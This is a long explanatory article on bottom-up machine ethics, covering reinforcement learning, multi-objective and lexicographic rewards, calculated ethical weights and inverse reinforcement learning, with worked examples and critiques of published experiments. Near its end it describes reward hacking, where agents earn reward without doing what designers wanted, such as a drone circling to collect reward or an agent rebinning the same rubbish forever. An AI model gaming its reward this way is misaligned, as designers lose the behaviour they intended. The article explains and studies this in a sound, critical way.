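# Bottom-up machine ethics: learning ethical behaviour with reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

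## What does it mean for a machine to learn ethics from the bottom up?

Bottom-up machine ethics is the attempt to have artificial agents learn ethical behaviour from rewards, demonstrations and human judgements, instead of following moral rules that a programmer wrote. It is a branch of machine ethics, a field that took shape in the mid-2000s and studies how autonomous robots and software can behave well towards people and other machines. The bottom-up approach has two main tools, reinforcement learning (RL) and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In RL, an agent learns by trial and error to collect the most reward over time, as measured by a reward function, a rule that scores states, actions or outcomes. In IRL, an algorithm observes behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it.

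### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" come from *Artificial Morality* (2005), a paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach on how to design agents that act as if they were moral agents. They chose the words "as if" to leave open whether a machine could be one. A top-down designer encodes an ethical theory or a set of rules before the agent starts its task. A bottom-up designer leaves the agent to discover, from examples or experience, which features of a situation matter morally. Hybrid designs combine the two. According to *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), Allen, Smit and Wallach compared the bottom-up approach to the way a young child picks up acceptable behaviour from other people without any explicit theory.

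The argument for having machines learn ethics starts from the limits of their designers' foresight. Separate teams and companies design the parts of a modern autonomous system, so nobody may fully understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) argues that engineers who treat ethics as a set of constraints have to choose between narrow ones ("Obey posted speed limits") and broad ones ("Never cause harm to a human being"), and decide which can be relaxed. Even a good choice yields only "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively as long as it meets only the kinds of situation its designers predicted.

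Allen met a mild form of the problem on a drive from Texas to California. Near the Pacific coast, a petrol pump rejected a credit card because the company's computer had found no purchases along the route and flagged the account. A person at the company removed the flag after hearing what had happened. The refusal did little harm, but the authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

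Encoding a whole ethical theory in a program does not cover every case, even though the theory is supposed to. Philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or no action at all, and no program can add up all the consequences of an act, because they never end. A system that learns from past cases can judge a new one without a rule for it, as long as the new case is similar enough to the old ones.

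That is a hope about generalisation, and it can fail, as rules can, when a new case resembles nothing in the training data. Allen, Wallach and Smit also had a doubt, because the closest existing model for a learning machine is the upbringing of children, which does not reliably produce moral adults. Vishwanath and Slavkovik go further in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), writing that with a bottom-up agent "we have no control over what the agent learns". This overstates the case, because whoever picks the examples or sets the rewards has a good deal of control, though no assurance about the result.

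### Two early learners

Researchers trained machines on ethical cases before reinforcement learning became the usual method. MedEthEx, an early system that Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in 2006, advised healthcare workers facing ethical dilemmas. It started from four duties in a standard textbook of biomedical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, do good (beneficence), avoid harm (non-maleficence) and treat patients justly. These are *prima facie* duties, meaning each carries weight but another can override it. The textbook does not specify which duty takes priority in a given case, so the system had to learn this.

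A biomedical ethicist supplied the training cases, estimating how strongly each possible action satisfied or violated each duty and naming the right action in each case. Suppose, with invented scores, that a patient turns down physiotherapy. Accepting the refusal scores +1 on autonomy and −1 on beneficence, pressing the patient to reconsider scores the reverse, and the ethicist says to accept. Another patient turns down an operation and will die without it. Accepting this refusal scores −2 on non-maleficence, and the ethicist says to press. One rule that fits both verdicts is "accept a refusal unless doing so violates non-maleficence at strength 2". MedEthEx searched for such rules using inductive logic programming, a technique that finds logical statements consistent with all the examples so far. For a new dilemma, it applied the current rule and cited the training cases to explain its advice.

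Marcello Guarini's system, also from 2006, was a neural network that learned from labelled examples to classify cases in which one person kills another or leaves them to die as acceptable or unacceptable. It had no list of duties. Guarini took the view of moral particularists, who hold that no universal principles exist and that one has to judge each case by itself. A second network, the Metanet, took the first one's outputs and was used to find pairs of similar cases with opposite verdicts. Any feature that differed within a pair might be the one that made the moral difference. Guarini needed this step because a neural network, unlike MedEthEx, does not produce a rule people can read. Zhong and colleagues treat that opacity as the main danger of relying on learning alone. They class Guarini's system as bottom-up and MedEthEx as hybrid, because MedEthEx began from published principles.

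### Reinforcement learning in one small example

MedEthEx and Guarini's network both judge a case that a person has already described. Neither has to act, observe the result and act again. The standard model for problems that require this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A promise made an hour ago can therefore affect the agent's choice only if the state still records it.

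The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. If the agent's Q-values are correct, the best policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

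Q-learning is a way of finding these values by experience. The agent starts with guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, "max" picks the best action a′ in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot meets a visitor who has dropped a walking stick. It can stop and help or drive past. Either way it then reaches the clear corridor beyond, where its best Q-value is 10, held fixed here for simplicity. Helping takes time, so its reward is −1, while the reward for driving past is 0. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and the current Q-value of helping is 4. When the robot tries helping, the bracket in the update comes to −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 4. Half of that is 2, so the Q-value of helping rises from 4 to 6. Over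 further tries it approaches 8. The Q-value of driving past approaches 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is higher, so the trained robot drives past.

Suppose a designer now adds 3 to the reward for helping. The same first update gives 4 + 0.5 × (2 + 9 − 4) = 7.5, the value settles at 11, and the robot learns to help. It has to try both actions many times to learn this, so during training it leaves some visitors to pick up their own sticks. This is one reason researchers usually train such agents in simulation.

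A table of Q-values is enough for a corridor, but chess and similar games have far too many states for a table, so researchers have a neural network estimate the values instead. This is called deep Q-learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review of attempts to combine the two fields, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) explain deep Q-learning and also describe actor-critic methods, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are.

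In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has to infer the bonus for helping from behaviour. It has a record of hospital porters who repeatedly stop to help visitors, although this delays their rounds, and it must find a reward function under which their conduct makes sense. Any bonus above 1 would explain the porters' behaviour in this example, so the learner cannot tell from it whether the bonus is 3 or 30. Once the learner has chosen a reward function, the robot can train on it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and may then act sensibly in corridors where no porter gave a demonstration.

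### What the machine learns and what people fix beforehand

"Learning ethics" can therefore mean two different things. The robot with the designer's bonus learned how to behave, but the designer decided that helping is worth a delay. A robot that infers its reward from the porters learns that judgement from data as well.

Published labels obscure the difference. Krening (2023) used Q-learning as a model of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone. A person lists the possible actions and their consequences and gives each consequence a value, and the machine calculates which sequence of actions has the highest total. Zhong and colleagues classify this as bottom-up because it uses reinforcement learning, but a person supplies every moral judgement in it. MedEthEx, which they classify as a hybrid, did learn something ethical, namely how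 much one duty weighs against another.

Another of their bottom-up examples is a conversational agent by Roselló-Marín and colleagues (2022), which asks people survey questions while they play a video game. To make it respectful, the designers penalised it for asking while the player was engaged in the game. The agent learned when to ask, but the designers had already decided what counted as respectful. Wu and Lin (2018) relied more on data. They pooled human feedback into a policy, compared the agent's own policy with it, and gave extra rewards for ethically relevant actions based on that comparison.

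Zhong and colleagues concede that the line between bottom-up and hybrid depends on who draws it. It makes more sense to treat "bottom-up" as a matter of degree and to ask which parts of each system a person fixed in advance. These may be the duties, the reward, the weights between competing rewards, or only the choice of examples. People always have some part in choosing the examples. Even with inverse reinforcement learning, somebody decides whose behaviour to record and which features (measurable aspects of a situation, such as whether the visitor needs a stick to walk) the reward may depend on.

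### What researchers have built, and how they test it

Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for works that contain "reinforcement learning" and a phrase such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" or "value alignment". They got 605 hits. They kept journal articles, conference papers and book chapters from before 4 January 2024, which leaves out most of the work on language models.

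The reviewers say in their introduction that they analysed 62 papers, but in their account of the method they give the number as 48. Sixty-two papers survived the first selection, and 48 remained after a stricter check that each was relevant both to machine ethics and to reinforcement learning. The number to use for the findings is 48, because the lists in which the reviewers sort the papers contain about fifty distinct works. The table below counts the entries in those lists by method, and a few papers appear in more than one row.

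| Method | Papers | How ethics usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 14 | Through one part of a standard algorithm, most often its reward |
| Multi-objective RL | 13 | As a separate reward beside the one for the task |
| IRL and its variants | 7 | Through a reward function inferred from demonstrations |
| Constrained or safe RL | 3 | As states or policies that the agent must avoid |
| Partially observable MDPs | 2 | Within a model in which the agent cannot see the full state |
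| Other | 5 | In various ways, for example through social or multi-agent learning |

Of the 42 papers that Vishwanath and colleagues sort by method, they list 19 under multi-objective or inverse reinforcement learning, so "many" would be more accurate than their statement that most researchers adopted these methods. Researchers usually build the ethics into the reward, which 22 papers modify, while eight modify the policy. The seven papers on inverse reinforcement learning are the clearest attempts to learn the ethical reward itself, though a few others, including Wu and Lin's, also build part of the reward from human data.

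The counts by ethical theory are less reliable, because most of the papers do not state their ethics explicitly and the reviewers had to assign a theory themselves. They placed 13 papers under the values of human experts, 12 under deontology (ethics as rules and duties), 11 under consequentialism (ethics as good outcomes) and four under virtue ethics (ethics as good character), and left five unspecified. If a paper codified norms or rules, they put it under deontology; otherwise, consequentialism was more or less the default. One team wrote four papers about a "public civility game", in which agents find rubbish in their way and should carry it to a bin instead of throwing it at one another. The reviewers classed two of the four as consequentialist and two as deontological.

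Reinforcement learning always maximises something, so Vishwanath and Slavkovik say one can argue that present-day AI is utilitarian by design. But maximising something need not produce utilitarian behaviour. A designer can give lying a penalty so large that no benefit ever makes up for it, and the agent will then behave as if lying were prohibited. Vishwanath and Slavkovik also acknowledge that designers can build norms and constraints into such systems.

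The review's most damaging finding is that hardly any test setting has been used outside the team that invented it. The reviewers judge that only one family of examples has caught on, the fair sharing of resources among several agents, which accounts for seven papers. Some of these use abstract foraging games on a grid, where agents may share food or steal it, and others use more realistic problems such as dividing water among communities. Two papers have an agent play Pac-Man under the rule that eating ghosts is wrong. Only two papers use moderately sophisticated simulations, one of a smart electricity grid and one of a financial market. Ten more are one-off examples, including one about patients' consent to treatment.

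It is also doubtful that all of this work concerns ethics. In several papers, the agent essentially learns to avoid forbidden squares on a grid, which could equally illustrate ordinary safety constraints. In one variant, the agent learns to play Tetris while respecting people's preferences about where the colours go. In another paper, a robot chef learns to cook what its owner likes. An algorithm that succeeds at these tasks has learned a constraint or a preference, but this does not show that the same method would work for a moral value.

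Because the settings differ so much, researchers generally compare their agent with one that has no ethical component. This comparison can show that the component changes behaviour in the intended direction. For example, if an agent with a penalty for theft steals less than an agent without one, that mostly confirms that reinforcement learning works. To support the argument for learning, researchers would need to compare the agent with a simple hand-coded rule in the same setting and show that learning did better.

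Evaluation is no better in the wider field. Nearly half of the top-down papers that Zhong and colleagues examined contain no evaluation, often because nobody had fully implemented the idea. Most bottom-up papers do include one, but it usually measures how well the system agrees with people's judgements, which are also what such systems learn from. The field has no standard metric, though some researchers have tried to make systems easier to compare. In 2023 Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas released *Ethical Smart Grid*, an open-source simulator in which the inhabitants of a grid consume and distribute energy, so that researchers can test different learning algorithms on the same problem of sharing it fairly. Zhong and colleagues note that many of these newer tools are not yet widely used.

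## How can a reward make an agent behave ethically?

The hospital robot learns to stop for visitors only if its bonus for helping exceeds 1. With two actions and one step, the designer can find that threshold by subtraction. In a longer task, the ethical reward has to outweigh task rewards that arrive later, or only sometimes, so the threshold is harder to find. A designer who writes the ethical reward by hand therefore has to decide what earns or loses reward, and then make the ethical reward large enough relative to the task rewards.

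### A sum, a constraint or a strict order

Suppose a delivery robot has to get past a queue of people. Pushing straight through earns 10 for the task and −2 for ethics, while going round earns 7 and +1. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the two rewards stay separate until a scalarisation function combines them into one number, usually by a weighted sum. If the task has weight 1 and ethics has weight w, pushing through scores 10 − 2w and going round scores 7 + w, so going round scores higher only when w exceeds 1.

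In a weighted sum, each weight sets how much one objective counts relative to the others. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of the field from an ethical point of view by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who has a bad back and is in no hurry. The passenger gives a weight of 0.1 to speed, 0.5 to saving money and 0.4 to comfort. With these weights, braking at a speed bump scores 1 and accelerating scores 0, so the car brakes. The main advantage of a weighted sum is that it combines the rewards into a single number, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from.

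However, some preferences do not fit any set of weights. Suppose there is a third route, on which the robot squeezes past the end of the queue and scores 8 and −1. Neither of the other routes beats it on both counts, so it belongs to the Pareto front, the set of policies that can gain on one objective only by losing on another. Yet no weight makes it the best choice. The rude route scores highest when the weight is below 1, and the considerate route when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the third route scores 7 and the other two score 8.

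A constraint can make the robot choose the squeeze. If the designer requires an ethical score of at least −1 on every trip, the squeeze is the qualifying route with the most task reward. If the limit applies only to the average across trips, the robot does better by taking the rude route on two trips in three and the considerate one on the third. Its ethical score then averages −1, and its task reward averages 9 instead of 8.

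Under a strict (lexicographic) order, the agent maximises the ethical objective first and uses the task reward only to choose among policies that tie on ethics. It therefore takes the considerate route, however large the task reward for the rude one.

| Route | Task | Ethics | Which method selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 10 | −2 | A weighted sum with an ethical weight below 1 |
| Squeeze | 8 | −1 | A constraint of at least −1 on every trip |
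| Considerate | 7 | +1 | A weighted sum with a weight above 1, or a strict order |

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that with a strict order, the designer also doesn't need to know how well the agent could behave. If the constraint were at least +2, the robot would have no permissible route, but under a strict order it would still take the best route available. The paper's simplest algorithm keeps a separate set of Q-values for each reward. In each state, it discards the actions whose Q-value for the first reward is more than a small tolerance below the best, then chooses among the rest by their Q-values for the second.

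They prove that this converges on the right policy if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest gap between the Q-values of any two actions, which a designer generally cannot know beforehand. If the tolerance is too large, the agent loses at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ on its first reward.

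The experiments were less successful than the proof. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of Skalse and colleagues' agents was the safest of all those tested but never earned any task reward. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) likewise reports that agents trained with earlier methods of this kind could fail to reach the goal. At a simulated road junction with dense traffic, Skalse and colleagues found that no algorithm learned to collide less often than an agent acting at random, but the agents still got better at reaching their destination. They call this failing gracefully, which is an odd description if the first reward stands for ethics, because one would want a driver who cannot avoid collisions to stay off the road.

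### Good on average, bad in some episodes

The loophole in a constraint on the average also appears in trained agents. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) uses Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources and fights hostile creatures. In the clearest of its three tests, cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation, and growing plants is a harmless alternative. An agent trained on the game score alone killed at least one animal in 95 per cent of episodes.

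They compared four methods: a fixed penalty for each violation, a weighted sum, a constraint on the average number of violations, and a budget for each episode. Under the budget, the game score counts for almost nothing in any episode that exceeds a set number of violations. The four methods were indistinguishable in average score and average violations. Bringing violations close to zero reduced the score by about 16 per cent, whichever method was used.

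Singh and colleagues then compared agents that had similar average scores and still did some killing. The agent with a budget of one kill exceeded it in 0.4 per cent of about 2,400 episodes. The agent with the constraint killed more than one animal in 1.3 per cent of episodes, and the agent with the weighted sum in 13.8 per cent. In a second test, on overharvesting wood, the agent with the budget overharvested in 10 per cent of episodes and the agent with the constraint in 55 per cent. The researchers trained each agent only three times, all in one game, so the exact figures may not carry over.

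They argue that an average is the wrong measure for this kind of harm, because sparing a cow in one episode does not revive a cow killed in another. That seems right. But the agent with the budget still killed an animal in about half of its episodes, because its designers had allowed it to kill one. The choice of method matters most to a designer who will tolerate some wrongdoing. If the designer will tolerate none, a weighted sum can work, provided the ethical weight is large enough.

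### How large must the ethical weight be?

A way to calculate that weight comes from Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They begin by turning a moral value, such as civility, into a reward. On their definition a value has two parts. The normative part is a list of norms that forbid, permit or require actions. The evaluative part scores actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to +1 (very praiseworthy). They want both because some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory, and a list of duties and prohibitions leaves these out. The rewards follow directly:

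- Normative reward: −1 for each norm that the action breaks.
- Evaluative reward: the action's praise score if it is positive, and otherwise 0.
- Ethical reward: the sum of the two.

An action that is blameworthy but permitted therefore costs the agent nothing.

A policy counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy could. The agent should learn whichever ethical policy earns the most task reward. This is a strict order, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues obtain it from a weighted sum, so that ordinary Q-learning can handle it. They find the weight in three steps:

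1. Compute the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for some positive weights, and note each one's expected task reward and ethical reward.
2. Pick out the policy with the most ethical reward and the runner-up.
3. Find the weight at which these two tie. With any larger weight, the ethical policy is the only winner.

In the queue example, the first step keeps the rude and considerate routes and drops the squeeze. The third step solves 7 + w = 10 − 2w, which gives a weight of w = 1.

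Their theorem states that, for any finite MDP and any moral value that fits the definition, the procedure produces a single reward under which every optimal policy is ethical and earns as much task reward as an ethical policy can. The proof uses the fact that an unethical policy may earn more task reward than the ethical one, but only by a fixed amount, so a large enough weight on the ethical difference makes up for it. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one weight is enough for all of them.

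The theorem also requires that at least one ethical policy exists. Such a policy must obey every norm and earn as much praise as any other policy could, including those that break norms. Suppose a robot could earn more praise by stealing medicine for the sick than by doing anything honest. The most praiseworthy policy then breaks a norm, so no policy is ethical by the definition and the theorem does not apply.

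Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately exclude moral dilemmas. They follow the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. He may be right, but conflicts between duties are a large part of why people want machine ethics, and all the cases that trained MedEthEx involved such conflicts.

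The researchers tested the method on a version of the public civility game in which two agents are on their way to work and only one of them learns. Throwing the rubbish aside is quicker for the learner than carrying it to the bin, but the rubbish may hit the other agent. The learner receives a reward of 20 for being at the goal and −1 for each step when it is not there. Hitting the other agent breaks the only norm and earns an ethical reward of −1, while using the bin earns +1. The convex hull consists of three policies.

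| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold is a weight of w = 7, the solution to 0.59 + 0.24w = 1.43 + 0.12w. With a weight of 7.1, an agent using Q-learning settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

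Discounting seems to be why the weight is as high as 7 when hitting someone and using the bin each count for only 1. The discount factor was 0.7, and 0.7⁴ is 0.24, so the reward for using the bin probably arrives after four steps. The regimented policy earns half as much, which would fit an agent that uses the bin only in the half of the runs where throwing the rubbish would hit somebody.

The weight therefore reflects the layout of the grid and the scale of the task reward as well as the importance of civility. If the designer multiplied every task reward by ten, the weight would rise from 7 to 70. The designer has to calculate the weight again for each environment, and the first step of the calculation requires a model of how that environment works.

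The guarantee also covers only the optimal policy. The agent still throws rubbish at its neighbour while it is learning, and if it never finds the optimal policy, the theorem does not cover what it does instead.

In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez extended the guarantee to several agents that learn together. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) handles several values in order of priority. The agent learned to respect safety, comfort and achievement (doing its own task), and it behaved differently when the order changed. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the earlier, theory-driven method as limited to small problems, and use deep reinforcement learning to approximate it in a larger game about gathering resources.

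### Numbers from a programmer or from a model

A calculated weight is only as good as the scores it multiplies, which programmers usually set by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, note that the penalty for a collision in research on self-driving cars ranges from −10 to −1,000. In one experiment they cite, experts needed four attempts on average to write a good reward for a four-by-four grid. They propose taking the numbers from mathematical models that specialists in the field already use.

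The researchers tried this on three simulated drones. One drops aid after a disaster, one crosses a game reserve and should not scare the animals, and one carries a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. Each drone flew in five grids of 20 by 20 squares. For each grid, they compared a single reward from a model with five versions of a reward that one programmer had set by hand, for a total of 90 experiments.

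The defibrillator model puts the patient's chance of survival at 0.549 × t^(−0.584), where t is the delay in minutes. The chance is 55 per cent after one minute, 37 per cent after two and 21 per cent after five, so a minute's delay matters much more early on than later. The game reserve example uses the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey, and its reward penalises any departure from the undisturbed ecosystem. The disaster example uses formulas that predict deaths, people affected and financial damage from an area's size, population and economic output.

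The modelled rewards did best in the game reserve. The drone with the modelled reward disturbed no wildlife in any of the five grids, while drones with hand-set rewards often did. In the disaster task, the modelled reward beat the average hand-set one in four of five grids on total damage relieved, and in three of five on damage relieved per square. In some grids, the best hand-set reward beat the modelled one. In the defibrillator task, the modelled reward only equalled the best hand-set one, a penalty of 1 per step.

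This comparison favours the models. Rigley and colleagues mostly compare the model with the average of the five hand-set versions, but a programmer would use the best one. They also measured disaster relief and survival with the same formulas that had supplied the modelled rewards, so those drones had been trained on the measures used to judge them. The five hand-set versions often performed very differently in the same grid, which shows that setting the numbers by hand can give erratic results.

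A programmer who uses a model still has to make moral judgements. For the disaster, the researchers made one when they assumed that deaths, people affected and financial damage matter equally, and so multiplied the three together.

### What happens when the ethical reward changes

A reward reflects what people thought was right when it was created, whether it comes from a programmer or a model. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) wanted agents that could adjust when a society's standards change. They simulated a neighbourhood that shares electricity, with 20 households, five offices and a school in the small version and 100 buildings in the larger one. Each building has its own agent, which at every step receives 11 numbers, such as the hour and its battery charge, and sets six others, such as how much energy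 to consume, buy and sell.

Quantities like these can take any value, so they do not fit in a table of Q-values. The QSOM algorithm gets round this with self-organising maps, networks of nodes that spread out to cover the data. In the version that worked best, one map has 144 nodes for typical situations and another has nine for typical actions, which brings the problem back to a table of 144 rows and nine columns. At each step, the agent does the following:

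1. It finds the situation node closest to what it observes.
2. It picks one of the nine actions, usually one with a high Q-value.
3. It alters that action slightly at random and carries it out.
4. If the result is better than expected, it moves the action node towards the altered version.
5. It updates the Q-values for that situation and action, and for similar ones.

The QDSOM algorithm works in the same way, but its maps adapt more readily when the data change. Learning algorithms often reduce the size of their corrections and the amount of random exploration over time. Chaput and colleagues kept both constant so that the agents could continue adapting. The drawback is that the agents never stop trying random actions that affect the neighbourhood.

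The ethical rewards for fairness and avoiding over-consumption measure the difference each agent makes. For fairness, the simulator compares how equally comfort is spread across the neighbourhood with how equally it would be spread without that agent. Another reward measures the agent's own comfort. In the hardest test, the agent is at first rewarded only for avoiding over-consumption. After 2,000 steps, its reward becomes the average of the over-consumption and fairness rewards, and after 6,000 steps the average also includes comfort. An agent can earn the first reward by using no energy at all, but it then loses the comfort reward when that is added, so it has to learn to use some energy while leaving enough for its neighbours.

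The table gives average scores in the small neighbourhood, with 1 being roughly the best possible score. The fixed reward is the one for avoiding over-consumption, and the changing reward is the three-stage test. Demand follows the same pattern every day in the daily version and varies with the seasons in the annual version. DDPG and MADDPG are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Daily, fixed | Daily, changing | Annual, fixed | Annual, changing |
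|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSOM | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| QDSOM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| DDPG | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| MADDPG | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

QSOM scored highest whenever the reward changed, but this is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks. Each score averages a whole run, including the steps before any change, so it doesn't measure how quickly the agents adjusted. Most scores were also higher with the changing reward, probably because fairness is easy. Every algorithm except MADDPG scored at least 0.99 on fairness alone.

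The daily results are the most convincing because QSOM and DDPG almost tied under the fixed reward, and DDPG fell 0.07 behind when the reward changed. In the annual version, DDPG was already far behind under the fixed reward. QDSOM did worse than QSOM throughout, although its maps are more adaptable.

The agents learned to follow whichever reward was in force. The researchers wrote all three stages and set the timetable. If a real neighbourhood came to care more about fairness, a person would have to notice and rewrite the reward before any agent could respond.

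### What the designer still has to decide and foresee

Vishwanath and colleagues conclude from their review that multi-objective and constrained methods can clearly produce a good deal of ethical behaviour. They want researchers to treat this as established and work on how a reward should represent ethics. The experiments support this view, because their designers settled the hard moral questions before training began. In the civility game, for example, the designers decided that throwing rubbish on the ground is permissible as long as it hits nobody. Many people would disagree, and no amount of training would reveal that disagreement.

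A designer also has to consider how an agent could earn the reward without doing what anyone wanted. This is called reward hacking, and it also affects language models. Chaput and colleagues saw that an agent could avoid over-consumption by using nothing, or maximise its comfort by using as much as possible, so they tried combining the rewards for restraint and comfort. One combination was a weighted sum, with weights of 0.8 for restraint and 0.2 for comfort. An agent that scored 0.9 for restraint and 0.1 for comfort would still get 0.74. When they multiplied the two rewards instead, the same agent would get only 0.09, so it could no longer score well while neglecting its own building.

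Rigley and colleagues shifted the values of the neediest areas down to zero or below. Otherwise, their drone might have circled over those areas forever, collecting reward on each pass, instead of finishing its route. Singh and colleagues acknowledge an unresolved flaw in their test of proportionate force. It counts killing a hostile creature more than five squares away as an unprovoked attack, even if the creature is already shooting at the agent.

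A larger ethical weight does not protect against mistakes like these. The theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guarantees that the agent collects as much ethical reward as possible under the reward as written. Suppose the agent in the civility game could take rubbish back out of the bin. Binning the same bag over and over would then earn the most praise, so it would be the ethical thing to do by the formal definition. With a large enough weight, the agent would keep doing this and never arrive at work.

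## How does an agent work out values from what people do?

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers the ethical reward from what people do, so nobody has to write it by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested using this to learn a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing.

The learner is given a Markov decision process without its reward function, and a set of demonstrations. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual setting, in which the learner knows everything about the environment except the reward. The learner then outputs a reward function, usually as a list of weights.

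Suppose people can cross a park in 2 steps by trampling one flower bed, or in 4 steps without trampling any. If 80 per cent take the longer route, they presumably care about the flowers. An algorithm has to represent that concern numerically.

### Why learn a reward instead of copying actions?

An agent could copy what people do. In behaviour cloning, a model trains on pairs of states and actions until it can predict what the expert would do in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. If the robot copies an expert's routes, it may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. If it instead learns a reward from those routes, the reward might favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which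 the robot can look for anywhere in the city.

Errors in copying also build up. A slightly wrong action puts the robot in a state that the demonstrations cover less well, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem by having the expert give the correct action for states the robot reaches, but the expert then has to keep helping during training.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared inverse reinforcement learning with copying the expert directly. They used a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried any reward. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while the copying methods needed far more. The test suited their algorithm, because the true reward was exactly the kind it could represent. The copying methods were also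 crude, and one acted at random in any square where it had not seen the expert.

Economists similarly estimate preferences to predict the effects of policies that have not been tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high, and has changed so little, that past data cannot show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then simulated other tax rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

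A prediction like this depends on people wanting the same things after the change as before it. A robot that uses a learned reward in a new place relies on the same assumption. To plan there, it also has to know how the new place works.

### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature of the state s, with a value between 0 and 1, and each w is the weight of a feature. In the park, the features are taking a step and trampling a bed. If a step lowers the reward by a and a trampled bed lowers it by b, the weights are −a and −b.

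The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected total reward of a policy is the dot product of the weights and these totals, w · μ(π). Ignoring discounting, the short route has feature expectations of (2, 1) for steps and beds, and the long route has (4, 0). The people in the park average 0.8 × (4, 0) + 0.2 × (2, 1) = (3.6, 0.2).

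A robot that also averages 3.6 steps and 0.2 trampled beds earns the same total reward as the people do, whatever a and b are. The learner can therefore perform as well as the demonstrator without ever finding the true weights. Abbeel and Ng use this fact in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Guess the weights. The best guess is the one under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. (The weights have a maximum overall size, or the learner could widen the margin just by scaling them up.)
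3. If that margin is smaller than a set tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the guessed weights, compute its feature expectations and go back to step 2.

The loop produces a collection of policies. A person can watch them and pick one, or the agent can pick one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its averages close to the demonstrator's.

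Suppose the robot in the park starts with the short route. On average, people walk 1.6 more steps than this and trample 0.8 fewer beds, so the first guess gives steps a positive weight and trampling a negative one. The long route is best under these weights. No weights now make the people's average better than both routes, so the loop stops. The robot takes the long route 80 per cent of the time, exactly as people do, but its weights imply that people enjoy the extra steps.

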